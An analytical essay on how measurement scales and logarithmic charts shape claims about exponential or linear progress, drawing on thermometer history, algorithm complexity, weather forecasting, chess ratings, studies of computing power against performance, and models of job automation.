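| Horizontal only | y = c × log₂(x) + k | each doubling of x adds c to y |
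| Both | y = a × x^b | each doubling of x multiplies y by 2^b |

A chart with years along the bottom and a log vertical axis is the usual way to show exponential growth. If the line rises from 100 to 10,000 over 20 years, the quantity has grown 100-fold, which is about 6.6 doublings, or one about every three years. These charts are common in the chip industry. According to a reader's comment on joelbkr's *Straight lines on graphs*, Moore joked that "Moore's law" had come to mean almost anything in the industry that looks straight on semi-log paper.

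A chart with a logarithmic axis makes large errors look small. If it is 12 centimetres tall and covers six powers of ten, a factor of two spans only 6 millimetres. A forecast that is twice the true value can therefore appear almost on the line. A planner who has to pay for the difference should also look at the figures on a linear axis.

A logarithmic chart makes linear growth look like a slowdown, since each doubling takes longer than the last. If a laboratory adds 10 instruments every year, its curve flattens. The flattening correctly shows a falling percentage growth rate, but a reader may take it to mean that fewer instruments arrive each year.

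Adding a constant can bend the line the other way. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 is straight on a log vertical axis. If every value includes a fixed extra 10, the series becomes 11, 12, 14, 18, and its growth rate rises from 9 per cent to 17 and then 29. It now looks faster than exponential. A company's total electricity use could behave like this if computers whose use doubles every year share a building with lighting whose use never changes. On an interval scale anyone can add such a constant, so Stevens reserved logarithms for ratio scales. (They also work on power scales, where a permitted change can make the line steeper or shallower but can't bend it.)

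Sometimes the logarithm is in the unit instead of the axis. A sound level that rises by 3 decibels a year makes a straight line on an ordinary chart, but the power of the sound is doubling every year. Elo ratings in chess are also logarithmic in the odds of winning.

A chart with a log horizontal axis usually shows how results change as some input increases. Suppose a system scores 50 points when its makers spend $1 million, 60 at $10 million, 70 at $100 million and 80 at $1 billion. These scores lie on a straight line, but the first 10-point gain cost an extra $9 million and the last cost an extra $900 million. Progress over time depends on how spending grows. If spending rises tenfold every five years, the score rises by 2 points a year, but if spending rises by the same number of dollars each year, the score rises ever more slowly. The straight line also means little unless a 10-point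 gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

When both axes are logarithmic, a straight line represents a power law. Wright's law gives such a line when unit cost is plotted against total units produced. If cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of total production, the slope is about –0.32, because 2^–0.32 is about 0.8. Changing dollars to euros moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The slope matters more than the line's appearance. A line with a slope of 0.5 climbs steadily across the whole chart, but a 100-fold increase in the input gives only a 10-fold increase in the output.

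The way someone collects data can also create a pattern on a log-log chart. Kurzweil has plotted how long ago historical milestones occurred against the time until the next milestone, using a log scale on both axes. Suppose the milestones occurred 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so each gap is 90 per cent of the time since the earlier event, and the points form a perfect straight line. History may have accelerated in this way, but a person who remembers recent events in more detail and lists fewer events the further back they go would draw the same line even if important events had occurred at a constant rate. Someone who did this in the year 1500 would have seen the same apparent acceleration towards 1500.

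### How the thermometer earned its equal degrees

Stevens describes how people mark equal degrees on a thermometer by assuming that equal expansions of the liquid mean equal rises in temperature. This works only if the liquid expands evenly with temperature, which nobody can check without a thermometer already known to be accurate. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang explains how physicists gradually overcame this circularity.

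The earliest instruments, thermoscopes, showed only whether one thing was hotter than another, so they gave an ordinal scale. Physicists then adopted fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, which gave them two reproducible temperatures to number. The fixed points didn't determine how to space the degrees between them. Chang reproduces readings from three thermometers, each containing a different liquid, that agree at 0 and 100 but differ in between.

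| Liquid | Readings as the temperature rises |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
| Alcohol | 0, 22, 44, 70, 100 |
| Water | 0, 5, 26, 57, 100 |

If an object warms by 25 degrees an hour on the mercury thermometer, the water thermometer rises by 5, 21, 31 and then 43 degrees in successive hours. The warming is steady on the mercury scale but speeds up on the water scale.

In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to choose between thermometer liquids by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, and mercury thermometers gave readings closest to the calculated values. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, which critics had good reason to doubt.

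In the 1840s Victor Regnault used a test with fewer assumptions. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all well-made thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely. These results were enough to rule out mercury as the standard, though they didn't prove that the air thermometer's degrees were equal.

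Theory eventually provided a definition of temperature that the comparisons had not. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based it on the efficiency of an ideal heat engine, which doesn't depend on how any particular substance expands. He and James Joule then worked out how far real gases departed from this definition, and the departures were small. Thomson's scale also has a true zero, so physicists could finally say that one temperature was twice another.

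Anyone with a measure of progress can copy Regnault's approach by comparing that measure with a second measure of the same thing, built in a different way. If both have equal intervals, plotting one against the other gives a straight line, so a curve shows that at least one of them doesn't. A straight line is weaker evidence that both do, because the two measures might share the same distortion, especially if their designers used the same scoring method.

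### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell argues that his own field skipped this work. Psychologists have mostly assumed that attributes such as intelligence are quantities, with differences that can be compared in size, and gone straight to building tests. Michell considers that assumption a factual claim that needs its own evidence.

IQ scores show the problem. Testers traditionally rank people by the number of correct answers, fit the ranks to a bell curve, and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. The gap from 85 to 100 therefore equals the gap from 115 to 130 by definition. If the testers had chosen a differently shaped curve, the ranks would be the same but the gaps would be different. Luce and Suppes defend the possibility of measurement in psychology, but they leave ability tests out of their account because nobody has stated and checked the conditions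 under which the scores would represent an attribute. AI capability scores built from test results have the same problem.

Michell objects that if an attribute has only an order, better instruments will never reveal equal intervals, because none exist. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, calls this the quantity objection and considers it the only argument that could settle the debate in favour of the pessimists. It would apply to "usefulness" or "technological progress" as much as to intelligence. The history of the thermometer doesn't refute it, since temperature turned out to have quantitative structure and other attributes may not.

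### When people know something about the gaps

In *On Measurement Scales*, Larroulet Philippi treats ordinal and interval scales as two ends of a range. At the interval end, researchers know that all the gaps between successive values are equal, while at the ordinal end they know so little about the gaps that any renumbering that preserves the order is as good as any other. Most researchers are somewhere in between. For example, someone who knows only that no gap is three times as large as another doesn't have an interval scale, but can reject any renumbering that implies otherwise.

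Even Mohs's scale, the standard example of an ordinal scale, may belong somewhere between ordinal and interval. Mohs thought the gaps were fairly similar except for the last one, between 9 and 10, and Larroulet Philippi reports that later research largely confirmed this. *Measurement Scales*, a page from an online statistics text, makes the same point about rating scales, where the difference between 1 and 2 may not equal the difference between 5 and 6 but is unlikely to be many times larger or smaller.

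Rough knowledge of this kind can be enough to show that progress has sped up. Suppose a product's rating rises by one step a year for five years, then by four steps a year for another five, and the largest step is at most three times the size of the smallest. The first five steps add up to at most 15 times the smallest step, and the next 20 add up to at least 20 times it, so progress was at least a third faster in the later period. If the rating had risen by only two steps a year in the later period, those 10 steps might have added up to less than the first five, and the ratings would not show which period had faster progress.

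Knowing only which gaps are larger also helps, because it can show acceleration, though not that growth is exponential. Suppes and Zinnes describe a scale on which people may change the numbers as long as larger gaps stay larger. In their example, 1, 2, 4, 8 becomes 1, 2, 5, 15. The increments change from 1, 2, 4 to 1, 3, 10, so they still grow, but no longer by a constant factor. With many levels to compare, though, the order of the gaps constrains the numbers more tightly. Suppes and Zinnes suggest that with about 20 levels, and no gap extremely large or small, the numbers come close to forming an interval scale.

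Stevens was less strict than his classification might suggest. He admitted that psychologists often got useful results by averaging ordinal data, and he advised caution instead of a ban. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object to software designers using his types to decide which analyses to offer, because this ignores long-standing criticisms and later developments in data analysis. Their objection is reasonable for someone exploring data, who can try an analysis and discard it. A published doubling time needs stronger support, because it changes whenever someone moves the zero or raises the scale to a power. Even knowing the gaps between values well doesn't tell you where the zero is.

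## Measuring performance: what more computing has bought

The size of the largest problem that a computer can solve in an hour is a count, so it has a true zero and can double. Mathematics alone is enough to calculate how much a faster computer increases that size. Finding the effect on chess ratings or forecast errors requires data, and the result depends partly on the scale used.

### How problem size grows with speed

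An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. In *Computers and Intractability*, Garey and Johnson (1979) measure an algorithm by the most time it can need for a problem of size n. In a polynomial algorithm, this time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^3. They call all other algorithms exponential, and a typical one takes 2^n steps.

For an algorithm that takes 2^n steps, such as an exhaustive search of strings of ones and zeros, doubling a computer's speed adds only one to the size of problem it can solve in a given time. If the algorithm takes n^3 steps, doubling the speed multiplies that size by about 1.26, the cube root of 2. The last two columns of the table are from Garey and Johnson, and the column for a doubling follows from the same calculation.

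| Steps for a problem of size n | Computer 2 times as fast | 100 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | size × 2 | size × 100 | size × 1,000 |
| n^2 | size × 1.41 | size × 10 | size × 31.6 |
| n^3 | size × 1.26 | size × 4.64 | size × 10 |
| n^5 | size × 1.15 | size × 2.5 | size × 3.98 |
| 2^n | size + 1 | size + 6.64 | size + 9.97 |
| 3^n | size + 0.63 | size + 4.19 | size + 6.29 |

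If the speed of computers doubles every two years, the largest problem that an algorithm taking n^3 steps can solve in an hour, where n is the size of the problem, doubles every six years. This growth is exponential, though slower than the hardware's. With an algorithm taking 2^n steps, the largest problem grows by one unit every two years, which is linear growth.

The difference in running time is just as large. At a million steps a second, the n^3 algorithm solves a problem of size 60 in about a fifth of a second, while the 2^n algorithm takes 366 centuries. But the 2^n algorithm is faster than the n^5 one for problems up to a size of about 20. These running times are also for the worst case. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for allocating limited resources, takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems but runs quickly on most real ones.

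A better algorithm can matter more than a faster computer. Sorting a list of n items by comparing every item with every other takes about n^2 steps, while better methods take about n × log₂(n). In an hour, a computer that carries out a trillion steps can sort a million items with the slower method and about 29 billion with a faster one. Sorting 29 billion items in an hour with the slower method would require a computer some 800 million times as fast, which is about 30 doublings of speed.

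Replacing an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one changes the shape of progress as well as its level. If a navigation program listed every possible route between two towns, the number of routes would grow exponentially with the number of junctions. Edsger Dijkstra's method, published in 1959, finds the shortest route in a number of steps roughly proportional to the square of the number of junctions. If computing power grew exponentially, the largest map the first program could handle would gain junctions at a steady rate, while the largest map Dijkstra's method could handle would grow exponentially.

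Nobody can count on such a change, though. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of towns, belongs to a large group of problems called NP-complete. A polynomial algorithm for any one of them would lead to polynomial algorithms for all the others, but nobody had found one when Garey and Johnson wrote, and most researchers suspected that none exists. Theoretical improvements also seem to have become rarer. According to *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, researchers discovered 25 new families of algorithms in the 1970s and improved the time complexity of 30 per cent of the families already known, and both figures fell in later decades. Researchers may have found the easier improvements first or turned to methods that give approximate answers.

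### Refining the weather grid

The computation needed for physics-based weather forecasting grows polynomially with resolution. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how conditions in each box change over a short time step. Halving the spacing in all three dimensions gives eight times as many boxes. The time step must also halve, because the calculation becomes unstable if the step is too long for the size of the boxes. The total computation therefore rises by a factor of 2^4 = 16, as Xue, Droegemeier and Weber explain in *Numerical Prediction of High-Impact Local Weather* (2008).

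In practice, they think halving the horizontal grid spacing multiplies the computing needed by about 8. The vertical levels are already close together, so they need less refinement, and the time step often doesn't have to halve either, but the formulas for physical processes too small for the grid tend to get more complicated. At a factor of 8 per halving, going from a 12-kilometre grid to a 1-kilometre grid takes 12^3 = 1,728 times the computing. NCAR's *Regional Climate Models* (2008) gives the same cube rule, which it attributes to twice as many grid points in each horizontal direction and twice as many time steps.

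If halving the grid spacing takes 16 times the computing, and computing power doubles every two years, the spacing halves every eight years. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) doubled its horizontal resolution at about that rate, according to *Increasing horizontal resolution in numerical weather prediction and climate simulations* (Wedi, 2014). Its grid spacing fell from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, about four and a half halvings in 37 years. The close match is partly luck, because forecasters also use computing for other things, such as running the same forecast dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions.

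Grid resolution has grown exponentially, but the public wants better forecasts, and a finer grid only partly provides them. ECMWF refined its grid from 16 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which, by the cube rule, requires between five and six times as much computing. Together with other upgrades, the change extended useful forecasts for Europe by up to half a day, according to ECMWF's *New forecast model cycle brings highest-ever resolution*. If every refinement of that size added half a day, the range of forecasts would grow linearly while the resolution grew exponentially. Wedi warned that simply refining the grid would soon become unaffordable and might not improve forecasts at all.

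### Results from five fields

Weather forecasts and chess programs are harder to study than algorithms for exact problems. Sherry and Thompson note in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) that these fields lack either a mathematically defined problem or provably optimal answers. Researchers therefore have to compare performance with computing power in the historical record. Thompson, Ge and Manso did this for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022).

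The chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019. Ratings before 2006 come from games against people, and those from 2006 onwards from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. Computing power is measured by the number of positions a program examines per second. For Go, each program's rank was worked out from the rank of its human opponents and the number of handicap stones, then converted into an Elo rating. The Go analysis starts in 1990 because little information exists about the computers that ran early programs.

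The weather data come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Thompson and colleagues compared the average error in NOAA's forecasts of maximum and minimum temperatures with the total capacity of its computers. The error in forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

Protein folding was the hardest case to document. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Research groups compete to predict these shapes in a contest called CASP, where a score of 100 on the GDT_TS scale means the prediction matches the shape found by experiment. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from the contest but could find or estimate the computing power used by only five systems.

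For oil, Thompson and colleagues studied BP's exploratory offshore wells in areas without known fields. Oil companies use computers to map underground rock from reflected seismic waves, and better maps should mean fewer dry wells. They had planned to include ExxonMobil, Total and Chevron too, but the first two had too few data points, and they didn't trust Chevron's figures, which often jumped between 0 and 100 per cent from one year to the next.

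In each field they fitted a line of the form

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

so b is the change in performance when computing power rises tenfold.

| Field | Data points | Change per tenfold increase in computing | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | 22 | error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% |
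| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Drilling success at BP | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |

For temperature forecasts four to seven days ahead, each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error by 0.30 to 0.36 °F. The share of variation explained by computing power fell to 73 per cent for the seventh day.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that these fields need exponential increases in computing power to achieve linear improvements in outcomes. Performance has improved steadily because computing power grew exponentially. NOAA's computing power grew by about 50 per cent a year, which is 0.18 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by 0.33 °F, the improvement for each tenfold increase, gives 0.06 °F a year, which matches the average yearly fall in the three-day forecast error between 1972 and 2017. For chess, where computing power grew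 by 38 per cent a year, the same calculation gives 34 Elo points a year, compared with an actual gain of 37.6.

They expect the pattern to hold more widely, because much of science and engineering relies on the same techniques, such as finer approximations and deeper searches. If so, once Moore's law ends and computing stops getting cheaper, the cost of steady progress would rise as fast as the computing power it requires.

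### What "share explained" means

MIT News reported that computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvements in these areas. The percentages are R² values, which measure how much of the variation in performance the fitted line accounts for. They don't separate improvement caused by hardware from improvement caused by programmers.

A high R² is easy to get when both series rise steadily over time. NOAA's computing power grew so regularly that the calendar year accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in its logarithm. Almost anything that increased steadily over those years would fit the computing data well, such as the number of weather satellites or the experience of the forecasters. Go has the lowest R², perhaps because its progress was less regular. In 2006 a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, made Go programs considerably stronger.

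The data also don't show whether the relationship is logarithmic. Economists usually assume a power law, in which performance is proportional to computing power raised to some exponent. Thompson and colleagues tried this form too, and it fit the data about equally well.

| Field | Variation explained, logarithmic fit | Variation explained, power-law fit | Size of exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 88% | 80% | 0.05 |
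| Go | 49% | 63% | 0.05 |
| Temperature three days ahead | 94% | 92% | 0.04 |
| Protein folding | 87% | 88% | 0.04 |
| Drilling success at BP | 85% | 78% | 0.11 |

The two columns of percentages aren't strictly comparable, since one measures variation in performance and the other measures variation in its logarithm. Even so, the results are too close to rule out either form. The difference matters because only the logarithmic form turns exponential growth in computing power into linear growth in performance. The 2022 abstract presents the result as a departure from the power law that economic theory usually assumes, but the abstract of *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2023) describes the same finding as "in line with economic theory".

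For temperature errors, which have a true zero, the logarithmic form and the power law both make sense, but they give different forecasts. Starting from 3.0 °F, the logarithmic line reaches zero after about nine more tenfold increases in computing. Zero error is impossible in an atmosphere that magnifies small disturbances, so the logarithmic form must eventually fail, though it may describe the past well. The power law reduces the error by about 8 per cent with each tenfold increase, so nine of them would reduce it to about 1.4 °F.

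For chess, the exponent of 0.05 has no meaning, because Elo ratings have an arbitrary zero.

### Whether computing caused the improvement

Thompson and colleagues admit that correlations between two rising series would normally be weak evidence of causation. Their main argument relies on experiments by the people who build these systems. NOAA, for example, can test the value of a computer twice as fast by giving its current one two hours for a calculation that normally has to finish in one. It uses the results to justify buying new machines. Thompson and colleagues also note that the organizations involved have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for computers, and presumably would have bought cheaper ones if the extra power had not helped. They acknowledge that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when programmers began spending less on hardware.

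These are good reasons to believe that computing power improves performance, but they don't show that it accounts for all 242 Elo points. Programmers improved their methods while computers got faster, and in a regression on computing power alone, the gains from better methods are counted as gains from hardware. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. The improvements in chess algorithms were large. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him in 1997.

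When planning its hardware, the Deep Blue team expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed. This separate estimate is close to the chess figure of 242 and gives it some support. It refers to the effect of a faster machine rather than a general improvement in chess programs.

Thompson and colleagues also compared changes from one observation to the next instead of levels, which removes the shared upward trend. The effect of a tenfold increase in computing power fell to 93 points in chess, and changes in computing power explained only 3 per cent of the changes in rating. In Go the effect was still 209 points. It fell to 0.21 °F for three-day temperature forecasts and to 22 percentage points for drilling, while forecasts four to seven days ahead showed no statistically significant effect. The effect for protein folding did not shrink, but there were only four changes to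 compare. Thompson and colleagues note that this test is demanding, because programmers may need several years to make full use of a new computer. Even so, the size of the effect is much less certain than the high R² values suggest.

### Elo points and the odds of winning

Chess ratings look linear because of how the Elo scale works. A lead of D points gives the stronger player odds of 10^(D/400), with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 242 points therefore gives odds of about 4 to 1. Since each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds by 4, the odds grow as a power of computing:

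odds = constant × (computing power)^0.6

The exponent is 242/400, or about 0.6, so doubling the computing power raises the odds by about 52 per cent.

Converting Elo points to odds also turns linear progress over time into exponential progress. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent grew by 24 per cent a year (10^(37.6/400) ≈ 1.24) and doubled about every three years. Go programs gained 84 points a year, so their odds grew by about 62 per cent a year, although this figure is less reliable because the ratings were converted from ranks.

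Someone watching the games might prefer a third measure, the program's score. Suppose a program starts 484 points behind a fixed opponent and gains 242 points with each tenfold increase in computing.

| Computing power | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Expected score in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | –484 | 0.06 | 6 |
| 10 | –242 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 242 | 4 | 80 |
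| 10,000 | 484 | 16 | 94 |
| 100,000 | 726 | 65 | 98 |

If computing power grows exponentially, the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially and the score follows an S-curve. All three columns describe the same games, and the results can't show which column measures chess strength. The chess record, which Felten used as an example of linear progress, therefore supports exponential progress just as well. Elo points are convenient for comparing players, but a tournament organizer who wants to know whether people can still compete with machines needs the score.

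The way programs choose moves explains why the rating rises so slowly with computing, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. Depth therefore grows with the logarithm of computing power, like the problem size for a 2^n algorithm. Smarter programs ignore unpromising moves. If a program considered only three moves at each point, a tenfold increase in computing would let it look about two moves further ahead instead of one. Depth would still grow linearly, but twice as fast.

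### Scores with a ceiling

A drilling success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so it can't grow exponentially or linearly for long. A company that started at 30 per cent and gained 43 percentage points from each tenfold increase in computing power would reach 73 per cent after the first increase and 116 per cent after the second. BP's computing power rose about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which is more than five tenfold increases.

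The estimate of 43 points depends on first removing a downward trend. Companies drill the easiest places first, and Thompson and colleagues estimate that BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 points a year if its computing power had not changed. BP's computing power grew by 70 per cent a year, which at 43 points per tenfold increase adds about 10 points a year. Taken literally, the two estimates imply that the success rate fell by 4 points a year. The extra computing may well have prevented a much steeper fall, which is different from a linear improvement in BP's drilling results. Someone who looked only at the success rate might wrongly conclude that the computers were useless.

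When a score is near its ceiling, the remaining error is often a better measure. An improvement from 98 to 99 per cent halves the number of failures, even though the score rises by only one percentage point. The remaining error also has a true zero and can, in principle, keep halving.

### Machine learning in weather forecasting

NOAA's data end in 2017, before machine learning changed how much computing a good forecast needs. A physics-based model solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. A machine-learning model is trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Most of the computing happens once, during training, and each forecast then takes little computing.

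ECMWF began regularly using AIFS, its first machine-learning model, on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based system. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed leading physics-based models on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, with gains of up to 20 per cent. On 1 July the centre added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. It runs more than ten times as fast as the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy, according to ECMWF (2025).

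These results don't fit the relationship in the NOAA data. On the line Thompson and colleagues fitted, a thousandfold reduction in computing would add about 1 °F to the error of a three-day forecast. Energy use is only a rough guide to computing, and ECMWF's measures differ from NOAA's, but a forecast that uses far less energy and is often more accurate can't lie on that line.

Part of the saving comes from a coarser grid, since the new model works at 31 kilometres and the physics-based one at 9. By the cube rule, moving a physics-based model from 9 to 31 kilometres would reduce its computing about 40-fold. If energy use is proportional to computing, the change of method accounts for a further factor of about 25. The energy comparison also covers only making a forecast, not training the model. The new model still depends on a physics-based analysis of current observations for its starting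 conditions, and ECMWF considers its physics-based system indispensable where users need fine detail.

More training also seems to bring larger gains than more computing did in the NOAA data. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five types of model under the same conditions to forecast the weather six hours ahead. They measured the average squared error, after adjusting for the different units of temperature, wind and other variables, and found that it follows a power law:

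error = constant × D^(–β)

D is the amount of data the model has processed during training, and the exponent β ranges from 0.34 to 0.51. For Aurora, the model with the highest exponent, ten times as much data reduces the squared error by a factor of up to 3.2, and the ordinary error by a factor of up to 1.8. For a model of fixed size, ten times as much data also takes ten times as much training computation. In the NOAA data, a tenfold increase in computing reduced the error in three-day forecasts by only about 8 per cent.

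The comparison is rough, since predicting six hours ahead is much easier. To forecast three days ahead, these models use each six-hour prediction as the starting point for the next, and errors build up. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) therefore examines how the exponent changes as the forecast extends further ahead. Yu and colleagues also found that different weather variables improve at different rates, so the overall error is only a rough guide to forecast quality.

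The power law may not continue much further with the data that forecasters now have. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) trained models with budgets of up to 6 × 10^19 operations and found that they improved predictably as the budget grew. They then used the trend to predict the results of two larger training runs, with about 5 and 37 times as much computing. In both runs, the error began to level off before it fell to the predicted value.

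A shortage of data is a likely reason. The standard dataset contains about 350,000 hourly snapshots of the global atmosphere, going back to 1979. Once a model has been trained on all of them, further training repeats the same weather, and the formula of Yu and colleagues counts these repeats towards D. Faster computers can't supply more decades of past weather, although finer snapshots might help. Forecasts improved slowly with more computing, then much faster, but this faster improvement may soon level off. Extending either trend from its own data would miss the change that followed.

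### Machine learning in protein folding

The five data points that Thompson and colleagues used for protein folding span the change of method. Two of them are AlphaFold1 and AlphaFold2, systems from the AI company DeepMind that learned from protein structures already known from experiments. The figure of 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing therefore reflects differences in method as well as in the amount of computing.

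Thompson and colleagues also analysed an experiment that kept the method the same. The Rosetta@home project, which borrows the idle time of volunteers' computers, gave its existing method more computing by letting it generate more candidate shapes for each protein. For the hardest proteins, those without a similar known structure to use as a guide, each tenfold increase raised the score by only about 0.3 points out of 100. The gain was 0.8 points for proteins of medium difficulty and 0.6 for the easiest. (Thompson and colleagues describe the gains as 3, 8 and 6 per cent, but their regression coefficients, on a scale from 0 to 1, correspond to the smaller figures.)

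At 0.3 points per tenfold increase in computing, a gain of 6.7 points would require more than 20 tenfold increases, far more than any computer could provide. Most of the apparent effect of computing therefore came from better methods, which also used more computing. AlphaFold2 needed a great deal of computing to reach its results, but the older method would have achieved little with the same amount.

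AlphaFold2 also left little room for higher scores. Its median score in the 2020 contest was about 92, so another 6.7 points would bring it almost to the maximum. Developers have since moved on to harder problems, such as predicting how proteins bind to DNA and drug molecules, which AlphaFold 3 attempted in 2024. A chart of the original score would show progress almost stopping after 2020, just as developers began applying the systems to new tasks.

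## Counting tasks when each doubling adds one

A performance score measures how well computers do one thing, so it stops tracking progress once developers move on to something else. Counting the tasks that computers can do, or the jobs in which they can replace people, avoids that problem. The ten-doublings case assumed that each doubling of hardware power adds one task. Robin Hanson's "Lognormal Jobs" gives a reason to expect roughly that pattern across a whole economy.

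### Hanson's argument as a formula

Hanson imagines that each kind of job needs a particular amount of computing power before a computer can replace the person doing it. In his Overcoming Bias post, he assumes that these amounts follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. Such distributions are common, and they arise when many independent factors multiply together. When computing power grows exponentially, its logarithm rises at a constant speed, so computers work their way through the bell curve at a constant speed too. As a formula:

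share done = Φ((log₂ C − μ) / σ)

C is the available computing power, μ is the average of the logarithms of the jobs' requirements, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely the requirements vary. Both μ and σ are in doublings. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point.

The result is an S-curve. The share of jobs done rises from 2 per cent to 16, 50, 84 and then 98 per cent, with each step taking σ doublings of computing power. How long this takes depends on σ, as the table shows for computing power that doubles every two years.

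| Share of jobs done | Years since 2%, if σ is 10 doublings | Years since 2%, if σ is 2 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 16% | 20 | 4 |
| 50% | 40 | 8 |
| 84% | 60 | 12 |
| 98% | 80 | 16 |

If σ is 10 doublings, a job one standard deviation above the average needs about a thousand times as much computing power as the average job. Computers then take over at most 2 per cent of all jobs a year, and between the 20th and 60th years the pace stays between 1.2 and 2 per cent, which most people would call steady. If σ is 2 doublings, the pace peaks at 10 per cent a year, and computers go from doing a sixth of all jobs to doing five-sixths in eight years. Hardware grows equally fast in both cases, so Hanson's conclusion depends on jobs varying very widely in how much computing power they need.

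The share rises in an exactly straight line only if the tasks' computing requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many tasks between 1 and 2 units of computing as between 1,000 and 2,000. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use this even spread for one of their scenarios. In that scenario, the complexity of the most complex task machines can do grows exponentially, while the share of tasks they can do rises in a straight line and reaches 100% after 20 years.

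Korinek and Suh also model a Pareto distribution, which has an endless tail of ever more demanding tasks. With hardware growing exponentially, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the number automated each year falls. At the 1 per cent a year they assume, both the remainder and the number automated each year halve every 69 years. Their fourth scenario mixes the two distributions, and a burst of automation is followed by a long period of slower automation.

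The Pareto version has some historical support. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the economist Charles Jones has used a century of data to show that the set of tasks not yet automated shrinks by about 2 per cent a year. After a century at that rate, about 13 per cent of the original tasks would remain, and machines would be taking over only about 13 per cent as many tasks a year as at the start. Progress measured by counting tasks would therefore slow, even though the percentage rate stayed constant.

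### Objections to a steady pace

Several readers of Hanson's post doubted that jobs vary so widely in the computing power they need. One, in the comments on Overcoming Bias, argued that perception and movement use a large part of the human brain, probably more than 5 per cent. Because evolution favours small brains, the reader reasoned, a computer probably can't do the same work with much less hardware. If many jobs need a large part of a brain, they need similar amounts of computing power, and once computers can do some of them they will soon do the rest. The reader put the chance of "a rapid flurry of automation" lasting about a decade at 20 per cent or more.

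Hanson replied that the distribution might combine a wide group of jobs that use little of the brain with a narrow group that use most of it. His claim would then hold until computing power approached the level the narrow group needs, when displacement might suddenly speed up. He guessed that most jobs belong to the wide group. He argued that nobody does jobs that need more than a human brain, and that jobs that need much less are far from the narrow group, so he saw no reason for many jobs to fall near the limit. This is a reasonable guess, but neither side had measured how much computing any job requires. The reader also acknowledged that the difficulty of writing the software might matter more than hardware.

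Another reader suggested that harder jobs tend to be more valuable, because many changes to a job make it both harder and more useful. People would then mostly do jobs near the limit of their abilities, which would again produce a cluster of jobs at the difficult end.

Arnold Kling's objection on Econlib, that the early part of a long S-curve can look straight, applies to Hanson's formula. With σ at 10 doublings, computers take over 0.27 per cent of jobs a year when they already do 2 per cent of jobs, and 1.2 per cent a year two decades later. The pace more than quadruples, but an observer with five years of rough data could easily miss the change. A reader of Kling's post applied the same reasoning to people instead of jobs. If the IQ equivalent of machines rises steadily, machines overtake 2 per cent of people at an IQ of 70, 16 per cent at 85 and half at 100. But that bell curve comes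 from how testers construct IQ scores, so it isn't evidence about machines.

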